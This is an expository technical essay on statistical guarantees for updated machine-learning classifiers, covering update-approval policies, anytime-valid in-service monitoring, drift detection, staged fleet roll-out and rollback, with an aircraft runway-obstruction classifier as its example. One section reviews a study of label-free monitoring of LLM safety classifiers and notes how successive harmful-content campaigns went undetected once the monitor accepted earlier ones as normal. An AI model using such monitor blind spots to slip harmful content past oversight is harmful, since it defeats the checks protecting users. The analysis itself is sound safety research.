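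*Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) bounds a classifier's error when the people it classifies respond to it. Each classifier therefore produces its own population, and one of the paper's bounds depends on the total variation distance between the populations that two classifiers produce. An update can shift the population just by changing the classifier people respond to. The manufacturer can't measure that shift before release, and these bounds are as coarse as the general bound.

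### A policy that learns how to approve updates

The approval policies that protect against bio-creep assume a constant population. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, dropped this assumption. No fixed policy suits every situation, because quick approval is best when updates are good and conditions are stable, but dangerous otherwise. Feng's policy, *learning to approve* (L2A), combines several approval strategies and gives more weight to those that work.

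In each period, the developer proposes a new version, the policy decides how much to rely on each version so far, and a new batch of labelled cases arrives. The strategies differ in their optimism about the developer's updates and about whether past performance predicts future performance. One approves every update, for example, and another repeatedly tests for non-inferiority. A third always *abstains*, which means that it refers the case to a human expert at a fixed cost δ. After each batch, L2A changes the weight of every strategy:

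new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−λ × average loss on the batch).

The loss measures how wrong the answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the speed of learning. In Feng's simulations, λ was about 1.6. At that speed, the weight of a strategy with a loss of 0.1 grows relative to that of one with a loss of 0.3 by a factor of about 1.4 per period, or about 25 over ten periods. The deployed product is a weighted mixture of versions that sometimes abstains.

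Feng proves that the expected average loss stays below δ + ε, where δ is the loss assigned to abstaining and ε is a margin that the regulator chooses. The bound is therefore loose if the human alternative performs poorly. It limits the average over the whole run, so good periods can offset bad ones. The proof also assumes a known limit on how much any version's expected loss can change over a few periods, and correct labels for a representative sample in every period. The runway records don't meet the labeling assumption because their labels are selective.

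Feng simulated 50 periods with 75 cases each and compared L2A with four fixed strategies. Repeated testing did well when the population was constant, but poorly when the simulation changed the population after each approval. A strategy designed for hostile conditions did the opposite. A version of L2A with 12 strategies matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four settings. It abstained more often when approvals changed the population than when the population was constant.

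Feng then replayed ten years of intensive care records from more than 40,000 patients, with a developer who every quarter retrained a model for predicting deaths. The locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every update gave an average loss of 0.075, while L2A and repeated testing each achieved about 0.08. The hospital had shifted the dates at random to protect privacy, which probably made the drift look smaller. When predicting one-to-five-star ratings from Yelp reviews, the locked model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Repeated testing performed best on this task, and L2A did almost as well.

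These results support L2A for a medical program that makes many errors and can refer difficult cases to a doctor. They do not help the runway manufacturer much. With *m* strategies, T periods and *n* labelled cases per period, Feng's bound on the average loss always exceeds δ by at least

√[ln *m* / (2*n*T)].

With 12 strategies and 100 occupied runways a month for a year, L2A's bound is 0.032, which is 32 times the runway limit. Reducing it to the limit of 0.001 would take about 1.2 million labelled demands. L2A may perform far better than its bound, but a safety case has to rely on the bound.

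### Old scenes or recent ones

A manufacturer can test new weights on stored scenes from previous years if the engineers have not used those scenes for training. This provides many test cases, but the older ones may no longer represent current conditions, and the airline collects only about 100 new scenes of occupied runways a month.

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) splits the error in a performance estimate into sampling error and bias from outdated data. If the tester averages results over a window of the last *k* periods, a larger *k* reduces the sampling error but increases the bias. Their method compares each window's average with those of all the shorter windows. If the averages differ by more than sampling noise can explain, it treats the excess as bias, then chooses the window with the smallest estimated total error. They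 prove that the result is as accurate as the best window's, up to a logarithmic factor.

The best window varied widely across the experiments. The share of machine-learning papers about deep learning changed slowly, and a 64-week window gave about a quarter of the error of a one-week window. Apartment prices in Dubai changed more abruptly, and windows of up to 16 months worked well while longer ones did worse. The adaptive method used no prior information about either pattern, and it came close to the best window for the prices and was somewhat worse than the best for the papers.

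It can't solve the problem for a failure-free test. If the classifier misses none of the stored scenes, every window has an average of zero, so the method finds no sign of bias and chooses the longest window. The tester has to assume a limit on the drift instead. Suppose the classifier's miss rate on one month's scenes can exceed its rate on the previous month's by at most Δ. After *k* clean months with 100 demands each, its current miss rate is at most

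3/(100*k*) + Δ(*k* − 1)/2

at 95% confidence. The first term shrinks as the window grows, but the second increases.

| Largest rise per month (Δ) | Best window | Bound on the current miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 77 months | 0.0008 |
| 0.0001 | 24 months | 0.0024 |
| 0.001 | 8 months | 0.0072 |

If the failure probability could rise by more than about 0.000017 a month, no window length brings the bound down to the limit of 0.001. Nobody could confirm from 100 demands a month that the rise stays below such a small figure, so the manufacturer can't base the claim on stored traffic alone.

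If the team stages 2,995 new scenes for each update, it doesn't have to choose between old and recent results, but it still has to decide what to stage. Recent traffic is the best guide to new kinds of obstruction, while older records help with conditions that recur. Han and colleagues note that their method does not use seasonal patterns. For an update due in January, older images from last winter may be more relevant than those from last summer.

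## Can monitoring in service keep the guarantee valid?

An airline can count misses in service and stop using the classifier when there are too many. This catches problems that no test team thought to stage, but it requires a rule for how many misses are too many. The usual rules fail when someone checks the count after every landing.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level limits the probability of a false alarm to 5% when the tester fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. Suppose the airline repeats the test after every demand, and the classifier's miss rate is exactly 0.001. One miss in the first 51 demands is significant at the 5% level. So are two in the first 355, three in the first 818 and four in the first 1,367. Each of these events has a probability of at most 5%, but the probability that at least one occurs and sets off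 a false alarm is about 13%. If the airline keeps checking indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed the effect of repeated checks by simulating 1,000 long series of random outcomes. An ordinary lower confidence bound at the 10% level was wrong about 10% of the time when they calculated it once. When they recalculated it as each series grew, the share of series in which it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10%. A Bonferroni correction for every check restores the guarantee but makes the test much less sensitive, because it doesn't account for successive checks sharing almost all their data.

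### A running likelihood ratio

An *anytime-valid test* keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often the airline looks and whenever it stops. The simplest one compares two miss rates, the limit of 0.001 and a rate that would clearly justify an alarm, such as 0.005. The monitor starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it after each demand by

- 0.005 / 0.001 = 5 if the classifier misses, and
- 0.995 / 0.999 ≈ 0.996 if it answers correctly.

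If the true miss rate is 0.001, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995 / 0.999) = 0.005 + 0.995 = 1.

The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game. The gambler can't raise the average outcome above 1 by choosing when to stop. If the ratio had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, stopping there would give an average above 1, which is impossible. In general, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as *Ville's inequality*. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the classifier. If the true miss rate is below 0.001, the average multiplier is below 1 and false alarms are even less likely.

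| Misses | Repeated 5% test gives an alarm if they fall within the first | Running ratio gives an alarm if they fall within the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 demands | never |
| 2 | 355 | 57 |
| 3 | 818 | 459 |
| 4 | 1,367 | 861 |

Outcomes can depend on each other as long as the probability of a miss on each demand, given everything that happened before, is at most 0.001. Successive video frames do not meet this condition.

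### How long detection takes

If the miss rate rises to 0.005, the logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of

0.005 × ln 5 + 0.995 × ln(0.995 / 0.999) ≈ 0.00406

per demand. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm comes after about 740 labelled demands and nearly four misses. This slightly understates the delay, because a miss usually carries the ratio well past 20, and the actual averages are about 890 demands and 4.5 misses. At 100 demands a month, the airline would wait about nine months.

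The acceptance test would have stopped the same classifier before its first landing, because a version with a miss rate of 0.005 has about one chance in three million of handling 2,995 demands without a miss. The monitor can detect the problem only after several real misses, each of which could have ended in a collision. Monitoring limits the harm from a bad version or a change in conditions, but it can't replace the acceptance test.

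Smaller increases are harder to detect. At a miss rate of 0.002, twice the limit, this ratio tends to shrink, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is below one half. A ratio designed to detect 0.002 would eventually do so, but only after about 8,400 demands, or seven years. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the classifier meets its limit.

A good record also delays the alarm. After 1,000 correct answers, the ratio has fallen to about 0.018, and if the miss rate then jumps to 0.005, the alarm takes about 1,900 more demands. One remedy, which Podkopaev and Ramdas describe, is to start a new test at every demand and raise the alarm when any test reaches its threshold. The guarantee then limits how often false alarms occur on average, instead of the chance that one ever occurs. Keeping false alarms at least 12,000 demands apart on average, or ten years of the airline's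 traffic, requires a threshold of 12,000 for each test instead of 20. A jump to 0.005 would then take up to about 2,500 demands to detect.

### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

The likelihood ratio works for a single yes-or-no error with a known limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas extended the idea to any bounded measure of loss, and to the common case where the developer knows the original error rate only from a sample. Their monitor calculates an upper bound on the error rate before deployment and a lower bound on the error rate in service, which stays valid however often the monitor updates it. It raises an alarm when

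lower bound in service > upper bound before deployment + tolerance.

The allowed false-alarm probability is split between the two bounds. Unlike many drift detectors, the monitor ignores changes in the inputs that do no harm. In one experiment, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, a network trained on clean handwritten digits received digits altered in various ways. Moving and distorting the digits slightly looked least harmful to a human eye, but only that change consistently set off the alarm. In another experiment, with fog added to photographs and a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest fog did.

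These tolerances are 50 to 100 times the runway limit. The method can also use a fixed limit instead of a comparison, which would suit the runway classifier better, but the delays calculated above show how much data that would take. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes a related detector whose expected delay varies inversely with the rise in the error rate.

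When conditions keep changing, the monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment. A good start can therefore hide a recent decline. If a classifier has a miss rate of 0.0005 for its first 1,000 demands and 0.005 after that, the average doesn't exceed 0.001 until 125 demands after the change, and the evidence for an alarm starts to build only then.

The same approach can monitor a classifier that learns during use. The likelihood ratio remains valid even if the weights change after every landing, provided that the limit is meant to hold for every version of the weights. But an alarm then applies to the whole series of versions, and the classifier may have made its misses with earlier weights than those in service when the alarm sounds. The manufacturer would have reason to stop the learning process but would not know from the alarm which weights are safe.

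### Faster alarms that answer a different question

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that adapts while the model stays fixed. For each new case, it calculates the share of earlier cases on which the model made a larger error. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor keeps a running score that tends to grow when the shares are uneven, and it raises an alarm when the score reaches 100 times its starting value. This threshold limits the false-alarm probability to 1%.

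Ordinary monitors of this kind also react to harmless changes. WATCH therefore runs a second monitor on the inputs alone. When this second monitor detects a shift, WATCH estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and reweights the earlier cases to match. It then raises the main alarm only if the errors still look unusual. An alarm from both monitors suggests an extreme change in the inputs, while an alarm from the main monitor alone suggests that the right answers have changed.

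Prinster and colleagues compared the average number of cases each method needed to detect a harmful change, over 200 runs with the same 1% false-alarm limit.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas's method |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast, though a monitor without the adaptation was equally fast in these tests. A monitor would take far longer with the runway classifier, because the tested models predicted numerical ranges meant to miss the true value 10% of the time, which is a hundred times the runway limit. The size of each error also gives a monitor more information than a plain "right" or "wrong" does.

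WATCH detects a change from the earlier cases, not a breach of a fixed limit. If the classifier was already too unreliable when those cases were collected, WATCH has no change to detect and raises no alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas observed this weakness in earlier monitors based on the same kind of bet. They also found that the evidence of a change can fade as the new conditions come to look normal.

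The guarantee in the first four versions of the WATCH paper omitted a condition on how a new case may depend on earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations and added the condition. They report that it holds in the setting they tested, so their experimental results remain valid.

### When labels are late or missing

All these monitors need the correct labels, except the one that tracks only the inputs. Late labels do not invalidate an anytime-valid test, but they delay detection. If investigators take three months to confirm each outcome, another 300 demands pass before the airline learns of a problem.

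Missing labels are a bigger problem when misses go unreported. If crews report only 40% of misses, as in the earlier example of selective labels, a true miss rate of 0.005 appears in the records as 0.002, and the ratio would probably never reach 20.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many labels that another model supplies. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

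error rate on unlabelled cases, by the model's labels
+ average of (true error − error by the model's labels) on labelled cases.

The second term corrects for the model's mistakes, so the estimate is right on average however bad the model is. A poor model makes the estimate noisier, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds. The method needs true labels for a representative sample of cases in every period. Methods without true labels must make assumptions about how reliable the model's labels are, and Zhang and colleagues point out that such assumptions are difficult to check.

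Suppose a ground radar detects 80% of the obstructions that the camera classifier misses, and never reports one that isn't there. Random inspections then only have to account for the other 20%, so the airline needs about a fifth as many. But if the runway is obstructed on 1 landing in 100 and the classifier misses 1 in 1,000 of those obstructions, inspectors would find one that both systems missed only once in 500,000 inspected landings. More accurate labels from the radar would help the airline more than improved statistical methods.

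### Monitoring and repairing a safety classifier

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) went further and tested a whole cycle of label-free detection, repair and acceptance. It used safety classifiers that read a user's request and a language model's response and decide whether to block them. Sandoval and Topcu trained small add-on models, called probes, to estimate from the classifier's internal state whether each verdict was wrong, with one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. The system reverses a verdict that is probably wrong and raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts become more frequent. It needs labels to train the probes but not to monitor traffic.

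To simulate drift, Sandoval and Topcu mixed one new category of harmful content at a time into recorded traffic, raising its share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They tried ten categories, with ten runs each, and the monitor detected all ten in every run. The median share at the first alarm was 11.5%, reached about 7,300 items after the increase began. By then, about 420 items from the new category had arrived.

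The monitor also gave false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without drift, or 16%. Its design allowed up to 30%, whereas work on anytime-valid tests usually allows 1% or 5%. A simpler monitor, which compared the distribution of the classifier's scores over time, also detected all 100 campaigns. It was slightly slower, with a median share of 13.4%, but gave no false alarms in the same 90 runs. All 90 runs came from one underlying stream, so both false-alarm rates are weak evidence about other traffic.

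After an alarm, the system labels 300 items, retrains the probes and tests them on a separate acceptance block of 300 labelled items. If they fail, it labels more items and tries again, up to four times. The new probes pass if the share of unsafe items the system catches is at most 5 percentage points lower than before the drift, and the share of safe items it blocks is at most 5 points higher. The repair passed within these limits in 79 of 100 episodes, including 64 at the first attempt. With as many labels as the data could supply, 87 passed. The other 13 would need the classifier itself to be retrained.

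Some repairs passed even though the new probes caught no more unsafe items in the acceptance block than the old ones. This happened in 35 of the 79 repairs. A language model labeled the items by applying the deployer's written policy, and it agreed with human annotators on 92% to 93% of items.

Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the monitor can miss a loss of accuracy if doubtful verdicts don't rise with it. This may have happened when they ran several campaigns one after another. Two of the five series ended with a campaign that raised no alarm, because the monitor had already accepted earlier attacks as normal traffic. Without an alarm there was no labelling, so nobody could tell whether those last campaigns did harm. All the drift was simulated, and the monitor has not been tested against an adversary who tries to avoid it.

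### What 300 labels can establish

The acceptance block is far too small to support claims about rare errors. Even if all 300 items were unsafe and the system caught every one, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate. Most of the items are safe, though. One block in the study contained only 47 unsafe items, and catching all 47 would give an upper bound of 6.2%. With the same proportion of unsafe items, a bound of 1 in 1,000 would take about 19,000 labels.

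Under the study's rule, a system could miss 11 of the 47 unsafe items on that block and still pass. Such a system could have a true miss rate of up to about 36%, at 95% confidence. A system that only just met the standard would pass more than half the time, because the test compares the measured rate with the standard and leaves no margin for sampling error. In one episode, a repair that had failed on a 300-item block passed on a set of 2,820 items.

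The same acceptance block is also used for every attempt in an episode, since the maximum of 1,500 labels covers four attempts of 300 and only one acceptance block of 300. The retraining never uses the items in this block, but four attempts give an inadequate repair up to four chances to pass by luck. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the attempts would protect against this, but would raise the bound from a perfect result on 47 items from 6.2% to 8.9%. The reuse could have affected only the 15 repairs that passed on the second attempt or later.

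A series of repairs can also cause bio-creep. The measured performance of each accepted repair becomes the standard for the next one, which may fall up to 5 points below it. The longest series had four repairs, so the share of unsafe items that the system caught could have fallen by 20 points without breaking the rule. Keeping the original standard for all repairs would prevent this.

### Expanding a fleet step by step

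A manufacturer can limit the harm from an undetected fault by starting with a few vehicles or airports and adding more as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast the manufacturer may expand, based on the probability that the fleet will complete a stated amount of future operation without a mishap.

In the simplest version, the assessor states a probability θ that the system has no dangerous faults at all, and makes no assumption about how often it fails if it has some. Let *k* be the amount of future operation divided by the amount already completed without a mishap. The guaranteed probability of no mishap is then the smallest value, over all *x* from 0 to 1, of

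[θ + (1 − θ)*x*^(*k*+1)] / [θ + (1 − θ)*x*],

where *x* is the probability that a faulty system would have survived the operation so far. For a 95% probability of no mishap, the model gives the following limits.

| Prior confidence in no faults (θ) | Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Future time, as a multiple of past time, if the fleet grows steadily from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |
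| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 95% | 100 | 9.05 |

A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster, as the last column shows. With *k* = 5, a fleet of constant size that has run for one year may run for five more. If the fleet has grown steadily during that year and continues to grow, the same evidence covers only about another year and a half. The very long allowance in the last row comes almost entirely from the prior, because the assessor was already 95% sure before the first trip.

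In one example, five vehicles operate for two years, then the manufacturer adds ten a month. The period covered by the evidence drops to 10 months when production starts. If the manufacturer adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below 15.4 months. A decision maker can use such figures to choose a production rate.

Few people would claim a 92% probability that a neural network has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues therefore also consider a belief that the failure probability is very small but not zero. This works as long as the fleet's total exposure stays low. If the runway classifier's assessor relies on a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the risk of at least one miss is about 1% over 100 demands and almost 10% over 1,000. Assessors can therefore use the model for the classifier's first few months, but not for its whole life.

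A single mishap reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a mishap would be alarming. It becomes unreasonable later, because even a system that meets its target will eventually have a mishap. They leave the treatment of later mishaps to further work.

### When an update arrives during the roll-out

The model assumes that the failure probability stays the same, so it applies only until the next update. Past operation counts as evidence for the new version only if the manufacturer can show convincingly that the update doesn't make the system less safe. Bishop and colleagues cite methods for quantifying confidence that an update meets this condition, but have not yet combined them with their model. That confidence is hard to justify for an ordinary retrained network, so the manufacturer should reset the operating record to zero and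 start again with a few vehicles.

Suppose the update arrives one year after production began in the example above, when 125 vehicles are in use. The manufacturer installs it on five of them, and they run for two months without a mishap. With *k* = 5, these 10 vehicle-months support 50 more, which the whole fleet would use up in 12 days. The manufacturer therefore has to expand in stages again, and the assessor must be 92% confident in the new version as well. If updates arrive every month, each version will be replaced before most of the fleet receives it.

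The runway airline must also choose whether to restart the likelihood ratio with each monthly version. If it does, a version with a miss rate of 0.005 has only about a 4% chance of setting off the alarm before its replacement arrives. If it instead continues the ratio across updates, it tests the claim that every version so far has met the limit, and its 5% false-alarm guarantee still holds. An alarm would then be evidence against the manufacturer's update process, though it wouldn't identify the bad version. The airline can run both ratios, since the continuous one checks the process and the restarted one can catch a very bad version quickly. But if each alarm is set at a ratio of 20, their combined false-alarm probability is up to 10%, even for a single version.

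### When it is safe to go back

Returning to the previous version seems the obvious response to an alarm because, unlike a new update, the old weights have already passed a test. The bound from that test still applies if the restored system is the same as the one tested, so the manufacturer must restore the image processing, the alarm threshold and any other software that affects the answer, as well as the weights.

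The old bound also depends on the old operating conditions. If the alarm came from a change at the airports, reverting to the old version may not help. If that version passed its test before inspection robots appeared on runways, the test gives no evidence about how well it detects them, and it may miss as many robots as the new version does. The manufacturer should run the old weights on the scenes that the new ones missed. If the old version gets them right, the update probably caused the problem. If it misses them too, the safer response is to switch the classifier off and tell the crews to rely on their own eyes and air traffic control.

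If the manufacturer released the update to correct a dangerous fault, going back to the old version restores that fault. The old version's test may have bounded the overall miss rate at 1 in 1,000, but the airline now knows that this version fails on one kind of runway, and may have to keep aircraft that depend on the classifier off those runways.

When a manufacturer releases an update, it can keep the old version running in the background, where only the engineers see its answers, and score both versions on the same demands. The engineers then have a current record for each version when an alarm sounds. At 100 demands a month, the old version's record can reveal a serious problem but is too short to renew its bound. If conditions have changed since the original test, the old version needs 2,995 fresh demands without a miss, just as a new one would.
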